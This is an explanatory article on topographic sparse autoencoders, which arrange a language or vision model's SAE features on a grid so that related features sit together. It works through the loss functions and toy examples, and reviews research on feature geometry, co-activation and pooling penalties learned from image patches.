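# Topographic sparse autoencoders: arranging learned features on a spatial map

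## What is a topographic sparse autoencoder, and what is it for?

A topographic sparse autoencoder is a tool for looking inside a neural network. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds another network's activations (the numbers that pass through one of its layers) from a few active features out of a large set. A feature is one unit of the SAE. Ideally it responds to a single concept, meaning a property of the input that a person could describe, such as text in Korean or the name of a city. The topographic variant also gives every feature a position on a map, usually a two-dimensional grid, and training rewards arrangements in which nearby features are related.

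Researchers want a map because SAEs learn so many features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did their detailed analysis on 4,096 features from a one-layer language model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. The features come as a numbered list in arbitrary order. Someone who discovers that feature 2,071 responds to legal contracts learns nothing about feature 2,072 and can't use the numbering to find other features about law. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from learning features to finding them. People can inspect only a small fraction by hand. The usual aids, such as ranking features by how often they are active or searching for ones similar to a known feature,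 only support local exploration and require the user to already have a query.

Maps of this kind are much older than SAEs. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to similar edge orientations tend to lie close together. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) reproduced some features of those orientation maps by placing the units of an image model on a square grid. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016) compares its grid of image elements to Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map. In Kohonen's method, the unit that best matches an input moves towards it, and so do that unit's neighbours on the grid.

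### How an SAE works

Single neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this idea. An SAE is meant to separate the overlapping features.

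Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $n$. In the baseline form that Gao and colleagues give, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $d_i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The whole set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Because the decoder is linear, the reconstruction is just a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. Training minimises

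$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Without a sparsity term, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything meaningful. A large $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but loses information; a small one does the reverse.

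A toy case shows what the penalty does. Take $n = 2$, $m = 4$, no biases, and the decoder directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), \quad d_4 = (-1, 0).$$

The input $x = (3, 4)$ can be reconstructed perfectly in at least two ways. Features 1 and 2 can do it with activations 3 and 4, for an L1 penalty of 7, or feature 3 can do it alone with activation 5, for a penalty of 5. With $\lambda = 1$, using feature 3 alone therefore gives the lower loss. That loss is $(5 - z_3)^2 + z_3$, which is smallest at $z_3 = 4.5$ rather than 5, so the reconstruction becomes $(2.7, 3.6)$. Gao and colleagues criticise L1 for this bias, which shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that should be large.

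Their alternative, the TopK rule, keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. If the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each decoder direction, the four values are 3, 4, 5 and −3. With $k = 1$, only feature 3 stays active, at its full value of 5, and the reconstruction is exact.

L0 is the average number of features active on one input. TopK fixes it at $k$. Under L1 it depends on the data. For a second input, $(-2, 2)$, the best code with $\lambda = 1$ uses features 2 and 4 at 1.5 each, so the L0 over the two inputs is 1.5. In practice, L0 is a small fraction of the dictionary size. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features at L0 targets of 80 and 160, so roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of the features are active on a given token (a word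 or piece of a word).

Feature 1 was inactive on both toy inputs. A feature that never, or almost never, becomes active is called a dead feature; Gao and colleagues apply the label after 10 million tokens without an activation. Large SAEs can have many of them. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million features, only 12 million of them alive. In their own runs, up to 90 per cent of features were dead before countermeasures reduced the share to 7 per cent in the 16-million-feature SAE. Dead features waste computation, and on a map they also take up positions, with no activity from which to judge whether they belong there.

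### Why the order of the features is arbitrary

Swap features 1 and 3 in the toy SAE, moving each one's encoder weights and decoder direction together. The code for $(3, 4)$ under TopK changes from $(0, 0, 5, 0)$ to $(5, 0, 0, 0)$, and the reconstruction is still $(3, 4)$. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the general case. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ by $PW_{\mathrm{enc}}$, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ by $Pb_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ by $W_{\mathrm{dec}}P^{\top}$. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the new code is $Pz$, and

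$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}P^{\top}Pz = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z.$$

Reordering the features of a standard sparse autoencoder, along with their weights, does not change the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty also stays the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and TopK keeps the same features regardless of their position in the list.

An SAE with $m$ features therefore has $m!$ equally good orders. For the toy SAE that is 24, and for 4,096 features it is a number with about 13,000 digits. The loss is the same for every order, so more data would not single one out. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points to conditions under which the dictionary has only one solution, but even that solution is unique only up to permutation and scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that one can stretch a decoder direction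 and shrink its activation to match, and that practitioners often remove this freedom by normalising the length of every direction. No comparably simple convention exists for order.

Features can be sorted. Peter and Søgaard rank them by mean squared activation, so that the first part of the list gives a usable reconstruction on its own, and Wang and colleagues add a loss that imposes a strict order during training. Both methods produce rankings, and two features that are adjacent in a ranking by importance matter about equally but aren't necessarily related.

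A map of related features has to come from somewhere else. One option is an extra term in the loss,

$$L_{\mathrm{topo}} = L + \mu\,T,$$

where $T$ is a cost that depends on which features occupy neighbouring positions and $\mu$ sets its weight. Exchanging two features leaves $L$ alone but generally changes $T$, so some arrangements are now better than others. The other option is to leave $L$ as it is and compute positions in a later step. Some freedom survives either way. On a grid whose edges wrap around, one can shift, turn or mirror the entire map without changing who is next to whom. "Top left" on such a map means nothing. All the information is in the neighbourhoods.

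### Three senses of "near"

"Related features" is a vague phrase, and papers on feature maps use "near" for three different things.

Two features are grid neighbours if they are adjacent in the layout, whether or not they are otherwise related. Every feature still has grid neighbours in a randomly shuffled layout, but they are useless for finding related features.

Decoder neighbours are features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity, $\cos(d_i, d_j) = d_i \cdot d_j / (\lVert d_i \rVert \lVert d_j \rVert)$. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the toy dictionary, features 2 and 3 have a cosine of 0.8, while features 2 and 4 have a cosine of 0. Computing this requires only the SAE's weights, without running any text through the model.

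Co-activation means that two features are active on the same input more often than expected by chance. If two features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, they should coincide by chance on one token in 10,000. If they coincide on one in 1,000, they co-activate at ten times the chance rate. This rate can change with the corpus used to measure it.

Features with similar decoder directions need not activate together, because the sparsity penalty discourages using two features where one is enough. In the toy SAE, features 2 and 3 point in similar directions but were never active together. Once feature 3 had accounted for $(3, 4)$, feature 2 had little left to contribute and would have added to the penalty. Features 2 and 4 are perpendicular, and they were active together on $(-2, 2)$ because reconstructing that input required both.

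The distinction also holds in larger models. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out that decoder cosine measures whether two features write in similar directions, not whether they are active on the same tokens. They studied causal links between features of separate SAEs at successive stages of a model. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, they found 38,125 cases in which removing one feature strongly changed a later one. In 88 per cent of these, neither of the two earlier features involved had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. The figure was 53.6 per cent in a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, so the size of the gap depends on the model. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post that builds graphs of GPT-2 features, notes that strongly co-activating features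 within a single SAE can also have dissimilar decoder vectors. It leaves open what that implies about how the model computes.

None of these is the same as sharing a meaning. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) list the nearest decoder neighbours of several features in Gemma-2-2B. One feature responds to mentions of competition and achievements, but its three closest decoder neighbours are described as responding to "structured data representations and definitions", vehicle crashes, and serum levels in medical text. Some of that mismatch may come from the descriptions, which a language model wrote and which can be wrong. Still, decoder neighbours in this SAE tended to be similar in how far back in the text their activations depend on the words, rather than in topic.

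Co-activation is also an unreliable guide to meaning. A feature for French and a feature for cooking instructions would both be active throughout a cookbook written in French, though they represent different things. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close in meaning but would seldom be active on the same token. So the significance of a report that a layout groups related features depends on which relation was measured and whether the training objective already rewarded it.

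### Where a layout can enter, and what it might bring

A layout can enter during the SAE's own training, through a term like $T$. The clearest models for this are dictionaries of image patches. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) arranges 400 dictionary elements on a 20 × 20 grid with wrapped edges and defines overlapping groups of elements, for instance all the 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, which then enter the sparsity cost. Each element develops under the influence of its neighbours, so the layout affects what the elements become as well as where they sit. (No published study appears to have done this for a language model's SAE and compared the result with an ordinary one.)

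The spatial arrangement can also be added after training, as a layout that leaves the features unchanged. *Forming a sparse representation for visual place recognition using a neurorobotic approach* (2021) describes a practical use in a system that recognises places from a moving vehicle. With an unsorted dictionary, a small shift of a landmark in the image could change the code drastically. A Kohonen network placed similar dictionary elements close together, so the system could pool the responses of neighbouring elements and tolerate the shift. For language models, layouts added after training have mostly been two-dimensional projections for people to look at, starting with the one Bricken and colleagues published alongside their features.

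The last place to impose a spatial layout is in the training of the network under study. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) add a spatial loss called TopoLoss while training vision and language models. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) build a language model whose units have positions in two dimensions. Both methods arrange the network's own units, so an ordinary SAE fitted to such a network still lists its features in arbitrary order. Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza fitted ordinary SAEs to an image model trained with TopoLoss in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. Their results are evidence about how a topographic network changes the features an SAE finds, but only indirect evidence about what arranging those features on a grid would do.

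Easier browsing is the most modest hoped-for gain. With a good layout, a reader who has found one feature about contracts could look at the features around it and notice regions that nobody had thought to search for. A post-hoc layout may well be enough for that.

A second hope is that groups of features would show up as patches on the map, since one concept is often spread over several features. He and colleagues suspect this kind of splitting when a 65,000-feature SAE recovers a model's behaviour less stably than a 16,000-feature one at the same L0. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies a related mechanism using points on a circle. When the thing to represent varies continuously, an SAE may be able to lower its loss by covering it with many features, perhaps at the expense of learning rarer ones. On a map, such a family of features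 could in principle appear as a strip or a ring, and a researcher could study or switch off the whole family at once.

The most ambitious hope is that the dictionary will contain fewer near-duplicate features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines redundancy as distinct features with near-identical decoder directions. Across hundreds of SAEs, it found redundancy worst among the features that contribute most to the total activation, which analysts are most likely to encounter. A post-hoc layout can gather these duplicates but cannot remove them. A layout imposed during training might prevent some from forming. It might also produce more, because copies easily satisfy a penalty that makes neighbours alike, and they would still make the map look well organised.

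## Do the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder already have neighbourhoods?

A map of features is useful only if some features are more closely related to each other than to the rest. An ordinary SAE's loss doesn't guarantee this, since no term in it rewards similar decoder directions for related features. If decoder directions were random and features were active independently, any order on the grid would come entirely from the topographic penalty.

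In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for neighbourhoods in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They tested whether features that are active in the same stretches of text also have similar decoder directions. Their main test used an SAE with about 16,000 features and an average L0 of 41, trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, roughly the middle of the model.

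### Lobes in a Gemma dictionary

To measure co-activation, Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large mixed collection of text and code, through the model. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and split these into blocks of 256. They counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block, which is a much looser standard than requiring both to be active on the same token.

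They then scored every pair of features. Let $N$ be the total number of blocks, $a$ and $b$ the numbers that contain the first and the second feature, and $c$ the number that contain both. The phi coefficient can then be written as

$$\phi = \frac{Nc - ab}{\sqrt{ab\,(N-a)(N-b)}}.$$

Suppose two features each occur in 100 of 1,000 blocks. By chance they would share 10 blocks, which gives $\phi = 0$. If they share 50 blocks, $\phi$ is about 0.44. A simpler score, the fraction of blocks in which the features are both present or both absent, rises only from 0.82 to 0.90, because most features are absent from most blocks. Li and colleagues tried that score and three others alongside $\phi$.

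The researchers used the scores to group the features by spectral clustering, which cuts a network of pairwise similarities into a chosen number of groups. They called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. To label the lobes, they recorded which one had the largest share of its features active in each block of text, in a separate run over 10,000 documents, and tallied the results by document type.

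Li and colleagues had not used decoder directions to find the lobes, so they tested whether the two agreed. First, they clustered the features again using only the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and computed the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The score was 954 standard deviations above the baseline they got by shuffling the labels of the cosine-based clusters. Second, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the 20 per cent of features they had held out. It beat a baseline that used random decoder directions by 74 standard deviations. Of the five scores, phi agreed best with the geometry in both tests.

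Those numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the agreement is. With 16,000 features, even a weak tendency can be highly statistically significant. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, for example, every code feature might have a component of 0.1 along one shared direction and be otherwise random. Two code features would then have an expected cosine of 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from the spread of about 0.03 between unrelated vectors. But along the shared direction, code features would average 0.1 and all others 0, with the same spread of 0.03, so a classifier could separate them easily. A lobe can therefore be obvious in aggregate even when most pairs of features inside it look unrelated. Some evidence also points to structure at the level of pairs. In the Gemma SAE, pairs of features with a higher decoder cosine also tended to have a higher phi, more clearly at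 layer 12 than at layer 0.

Li and colleagues also looked for structure at smaller and larger scales, though these results matter less for a map. At the small scale, they searched for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, where the step from man to woman matches the step from king to queen. Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. They found cleaner shapes in the model's own activations after removing irrelevant directions, such as one that tracked word length, using a method that requires specifying which word pairs belong together. This is evidence about Gemma's activations more than about its SAE features. At the largest scale, the cloud of decoder directions is stretched. Its variance along successive principal axes falls roughly as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. The variance of a random cloud with no preferred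 direction would fall much more slowly. The stretching shows that the directions are unevenly spread, but not which features are close to each other.

### Why would related features lie close together?

Li and colleagues don't explain why this structure forms. The usual form of the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict it. Under that hypothesis, feature directions overlap only because the network has more features than dimensions. Overlap causes interference, so training should keep it small, and it shouldn't matter which features overlap.

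Jake Mendel made this point in a 2024 Apollo Research post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Suppose someone had a perfect description of every feature in a model and knew that an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions. If superposition were the whole story, they could choose any nearly perpendicular set of directions and build an equally good activation space. Mendel argues that their version would lack information the model can use. The best example is a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that language models represent the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, which is more notable than the seven days merely having similar directions. Mendel adds that two-dimensional plots of SAE features show many recognisable groups, and that when a larger SAE splits one feature into several, their directions remain related.

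Mendel mentions in passing a loophole in the argument, which is that the explanation could also include the correlations between features. A commenter replied that the correlations between all pairs fix everything except a rotation of the space, so one could object that the circles and clusters "just" display correlations. The commenter still thought the evidence refuted a version of the hypothesis in which only the total interference on each feature matters. Adam Scherlis praised the post in a later review, but his one complaint was that Mendel's concession was "giving the entire game away", because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves.

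Whether that settles the matter depends on what "correlations" means. If it means the dot products between feature directions, the reply is true by geometry. In the toy dictionary from the previous section, $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$, $d_1 \cdot d_3 = 0.6$, $d_2 \cdot d_3 = 0.8$ and $d_1 \cdot d_4 = -1$. Once we place $d_1$ on the unit circle and $d_2$ at right angles to it, the other two have only one possible position each. But the dot products only restate the decoder geometry, so they can't explain it. An explanation needs correlations between activations, which one could measure without looking at the decoder. Whether features that occur together end up with similar directions is then an empirical question.

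Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this in a small model where they knew the true features. Each input lists which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. An autoencoder compresses this list into far fewer dimensions, giving each word a direction $w_i$, and then reconstructs it. (The autoencoder stands in for the language model here, since an SAE expands its input into more features.) With $f_j = 1$ if word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction of word $i$ is

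$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from other words, which can help when words often occur together. For example, a positive dot product between "December" and "Christmas" lets each word contribute evidence for the other, while the ReLU and a negative bias $b_i$ suppress false positives. If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and the best arrangement would keep the dot products small. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours sharing directions, because keeping $d$ words apart takes squared weights that sum to roughly $d$, whereas projecting them onto $m$ shared dimensions takes only $m$.

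The words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports when compressed to 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months formed a circle, because January shares more passages with December and February than with August. So word correlations alone produced both the clusters and the kind of ordered circle that Mendel placed outside the superposition hypothesis. The model is far simpler than a language model, but its results make the reply to Mendel much more convincing, especially for clusters, which matter most for a map.

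Correlations don't explain all of the geometry, though. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network to judge the relative position of two US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, from which a linear readout could place held-out cities accurately ($R^2 = 0.98$). Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22 per cent. The geometry arose because the task required coordinates, and could not have been predicted from which cities occur together.

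### Where co-activation and decoder similarity part

*The Geometry of Concepts* restricts its claim to clusters "at coarse enough scale". This matters because studies that measure co-activation token by token find a much weaker link with decoder similarity. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, can easily co-occur in a block of 256 tokens but seldom activate on the same token.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) compared the co-activation of features with the similarity of their decoder directions in a dictionary for the vision model DINOv2. The correlation was 0.28, so either one accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in the other. The pairs that co-activated most strongly were often far apart in a two-dimensional plot of the decoder directions.

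Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, found an even wider gap in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Its features formed 6 to 12 co-activation modules per layer, with recognisable themes such as the cell cycle or immune signalling. Yet decoder cosines were barely higher within modules than between them, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and pictures of the decoder directions came out as structureless clouds. These modules are about as coarse as the Gemma lobes, so coarse agreement can't be taken for granted in every kind of model. (Average cosines are a blunt test, however, and could miss a weak shared direction like the one in the example above. Kendiukhov did not report a classifier test like the one on Gemma.)

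For fine structure in a language model, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, took the three features most involved in representing each of colours, days and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. They checked which of five similarity measures would sort the nine features into their three families. Decoder cosine failed, as did the plain correlation of activation sizes. Conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, gave a clear separation. So did an Ising model, a tool from physics that assigns each pattern of activity the probability

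$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The terms $h_i$ absorb how often each feature is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ is the direct link between two features once the model has accounted for all the others. A strongly negative $J_{ij}$ is informative too. If one feature covers Monday and another covers Tuesday, they exclude each other, and Bhalla and colleagues treat strong exclusion as a sign that two features belong to the same family. Decoder cosine can miss such families because features that jointly represent a curved structure may be nearly perpendicular.

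Nine features are a small sample, and there is contrary evidence. In the comments on Mendel's post, a co-author of the paper on circular days reported that the team had found the circles by clustering features whose decoder vectors had high cosine similarity. Clustering by how often features were active together had turned up nothing interesting. Of about 2,000 cosine clusters in the language model Mistral-7B, only the days and the months clearly stood out.

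Co-activation may also become a less useful basis for a map as SAEs grow. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE features are independent, and that only a small fraction form clusters of features that co-occur more than chance predicts. Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports that in GPT-2 Small these clusters become smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. A map could also use other relations between features. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compared GPT-2 features by the words that appear together around their activations, and recovered families, such as code-like templates, that decoder cosine did not.

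The designer of a layout therefore has to choose which relation it should follow. Maps based on decoder similarity and co-activation could both put code in one corner and dialogue in another, at least for a model like Gemma, but they would differ within those regions. A map of decoder similarity would group near-duplicates and features that push the model's activations in the same direction. A map of token-level co-activation would place a feature for French beside one for cooking if the corpus contained enough French cookbooks, but token-level counts would give no basis for placing Monday beside Tuesday. Counting co-activation over longer blocks of text would bring the weekdays together again, but would also mix in everything else that tends to appear in the same documents. The longer blocks seem better for browsing by topic, while decoder similarity is better suited to finding duplicates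 or groups of features to switch off together because they have the same effect.

### Do the lobes belong to the model or to the text?

Li and colleagues' measurements could all be accurate and still reveal little about Gemma. Code contains brackets and keywords that are rare in parliamentary debates, so a set of features that each detected a single token would split into a code lobe and an English lobe, whatever the network did with those tokens. Mendel raises a similar worry by imagining a space in which the distance between two sentences equals their difference in meaning. Sentences would form clusters in this space because the world and the dataset contain many similar sentences, and a method like an SAE might find the clusters but miss how the space is organised.

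Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained network. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroys the regularities of the text before they reach the network. But in the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the randomised models they stayed tied to one or a few.

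The baselines in the Gemma study can't settle the sceptic's objection, because shuffled labels and random directions break the link between features and text. A better test would follow Heap and colleagues and randomise Gemma-2-2B's weights while keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix, then train an SAE of the same size and sparsity on the same text and repeat the whole analysis. The co-activation lobes would probably survive, because they depend on little more than features that respond to tokens. If the agreement between those lobes and the decoder directions were as high in the randomised model, the text and the architecture would be enough to explain it. A sharp drop would mean that Gemma's training had moved related features closer together. Heap and colleagues also ran a version that keeps the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.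 Including that version would show how much of the agreement is already present before the first layer.

Even a sharp drop would not show that Gemma uses the arrangement. Prieto and colleagues' model learned a circle of months, but the circle reflected only which words share a passage. Showing use would require an intervention like the one they made on the city coordinates. One would remove the directions shared by a lobe of code features, leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the model gets worse at code in particular. Someone who only wants to browse features doesn't need this evidence, because a region of code features is equally easy to find whether its order comes from the model or from the text.

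## How can training make neighbouring features active together?

The usual method is to change the sparsity penalty. The L1 penalty of an ordinary SAE sums individual activations, so it is the same wherever the active features sit on the grid. A pooling penalty instead sums over small, overlapping groups of grid neighbours, so it is smaller when the active features are close together.

Researchers developed this method on patches of photographs, mostly between 2001 and 2011. No published study appears to have trained an SAE with a grid over its features on activations from a language or vision model. Claims about how the method would work in a modern SAE are therefore inferred from the results on images.

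### A cost that depends on position

Arrange the $m$ features on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that every feature has eight grid neighbours, and treat each position as the centre of a 3 × 3 group. There are then $m$ groups, and each feature belongs to nine of them. Write $z_g$ for the activations in group $g$. The pooling penalty is the sum of the groups' Euclidean norms,

$$T(z) = \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2 = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} z_i^2},$$

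and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,T(z)$. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* writes the SAE loss with an unspecified sparsity term, for which L1 is one choice. $T$ can take the same place.

If only one feature is active, with activation 1, each of its nine groups has norm 1 and the pooling penalty is 9. (Dividing $\lambda$ by nine makes this comparable with L1.) If two features are active, each with activation 1, the L1 penalty is 2 wherever they are on the map. The pooling penalty is 18 if they are far enough apart to share no groups. If they are side by side, six groups contain both and have norm $\sqrt{2}$, three contain only the first, and three contain only the second, so the pooling penalty is $6\sqrt{2} + 6 \approx 14.5$. In general, the pooling penalty for two such features that share $s$ groups is $18 - (2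 - \sqrt{2})\,s$.

| Position of the second feature | Groups in common | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 6 | 14.5 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 4 | 15.7 |
| Two steps along a row | 3 | 16.2 |
| Two steps along, one up | 2 | 16.8 |
| Two steps along, two up | 1 | 17.4 |
| Further away | 0 | 18 |

The square root makes $T$ smaller when the active features are neighbours. Without it, each feature would add nine times its squared activation, wherever it sat on the map. If $T$ instead added plain activations inside each group, it would equal nine times the L1 norm. With the root, further activity adds less to $T$ in a group that is already active.

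In *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity*, Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) treat $T$ as one member of a family of norms. If each group contains a single feature, the norm is L1. Groups that don't overlap switch whole blocks on or off, while overlapping groups set neighbourhoods to zero together. Mairal and colleagues distinguish this family from a similar-looking norm by Jacob and colleagues, which splits the code into pieces that each fit inside one group and adds up the lengths of the pieces. Under that norm, two features with activation 1 would have a total penalty of $\sqrt{2}$ if they fit inside one 3 × 3 block and 2 otherwise, so the reduction for nearby features would stop abruptly instead of fading with distance.

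### Why co-active features end up side by side

If two features are active together on 1 per cent of inputs, each with activation 1, placing them side by side rather than far apart lowers the loss by about 3.5 on each of those inputs, or 0.035 averaged over all inputs. Their distance makes no difference on inputs where only one of them is active. So, roughly speaking, the loss is lowest when the features that are most often active together are closest to each other.

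Training can't pick a feature up and move it, though. The positions are fixed, and what changes is the concept that the feature at each position responds to. To see how, let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of an input that the active features have not yet explained, and consider switching on an inactive feature $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon\, d_i \cdot r$. The penalty rises by $\lambda k_i \varepsilon$, where $k_i$ is the number of the feature's nine groups in which nothing else is active. (In the other groups the norm grows only with $\varepsilon^2$.) The feature therefore comes on only if

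$$2\, d_i \cdot r > \lambda k_i.$$

For an isolated feature, $k_i = 9$. Beside one active feature, $k_i$ is 3, so a third of the benefit is enough to switch the feature on. With an active feature on each side, $k_i$ is 0, and any positive match with the unexplained part will switch the feature on. The penalty therefore tends to fill gaps, and the active features form patches.

The dictionary then adapts to these patches. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* uses a learning rule that moves each decoder direction towards $r$ in proportion to its feature's activation. A feature beside a vertical-edge detector is active mostly on images with vertical edges and learns from what is left over in those images, so it comes to represent something that accompanies vertical edges. The two features are then active together more often, which strengthens the effect.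 This is how co-active features "drift" together.

### Maps learned from image patches

The idea goes back to *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001). Ordinary independent component analysis (ICA) writes an input as $x = As$ and looks for components $s_i$ that are statistically independent. These components have no meaningful order, and in practice they are not fully independent. In images, one component's value does not help predict the sign of another's, but large values of either sign tend to occur together. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this a correlation of energies, $\mathrm{cov}(s_i^2, s_j^2) > 0$. It arises, for instance, if $s_i = \sigma z_i$ and $s_j = \sigma z_j$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are independent with mean zero and the common factor $\sigma$ varies from input to input.

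Their model gives grid neighbours overlapping sources of variance, so that energies correlate nearby and hardly at all at a distance. The exact likelihood contains an integral that they could not solve, so they maximised an approximation,

$$\sum_j G\Big(\sum_i h(i,j)\, s_i^2\Big),$$

where $h(i,j)$ is 1 for grid neighbours and 0 otherwise. One of their choices for $G$ is a negative multiple of the square root. With that choice, maximising the approximation is the same as minimising the pooling penalty. A logarithmic $G$ gave essentially the same maps, whereas a quadratic one worked badly.

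Topographic ICA was trained on 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from wildlife photographs, with 160 components on a wrapped grid. The components were small patches of stripes, like those of ordinary ICA, but they were ordered on the grid. With 3 × 3 groups, stripe width was an important factor in the layout. With 5 × 5 groups, orientation and location were the main factors instead. Groups shaped like a five-cell cross were too small and gave a map closer to ordinary ICA. For the 3 × 3 map, the correlation between the components' energies fell with grid distance and then levelled off above zero.

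Unlike most of the later studies, this one also compares its method with the same method without a map. By one approximate measure of redundancy, topographic and ordinary ICA differed by about 2 per cent, against 50 per cent between ordinary ICA and principal component analysis. So the layout did little harm, at least by that measure. But the training forced the components to be uncorrelated and their filters to be perpendicular (after a rescaling of the data), which makes duplicates impossible, and SAEs have no such constraint. Because the filters were perpendicular, every pair was equally far apart, so similarity of direction could not have produced the order on the map. This shows that a map can follow co-activation alone.

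A second experiment used two minutes of magnetic recordings from a person's head, with 20 components arranged on a ring. Seven muscle signals from biting the teeth ended up next to each other, as did two signals from eye movements. The heartbeat was next to a signal from a digital watch lying a metre away. The muscle cluster appeared in nearly every run and the eye cluster in many, but the heartbeat and the watch were not consistently adjacent. Even a component unrelated to any other has neighbours on a ring, so repeating the training is a simple way to find out which adjacencies reflect a real relationship.

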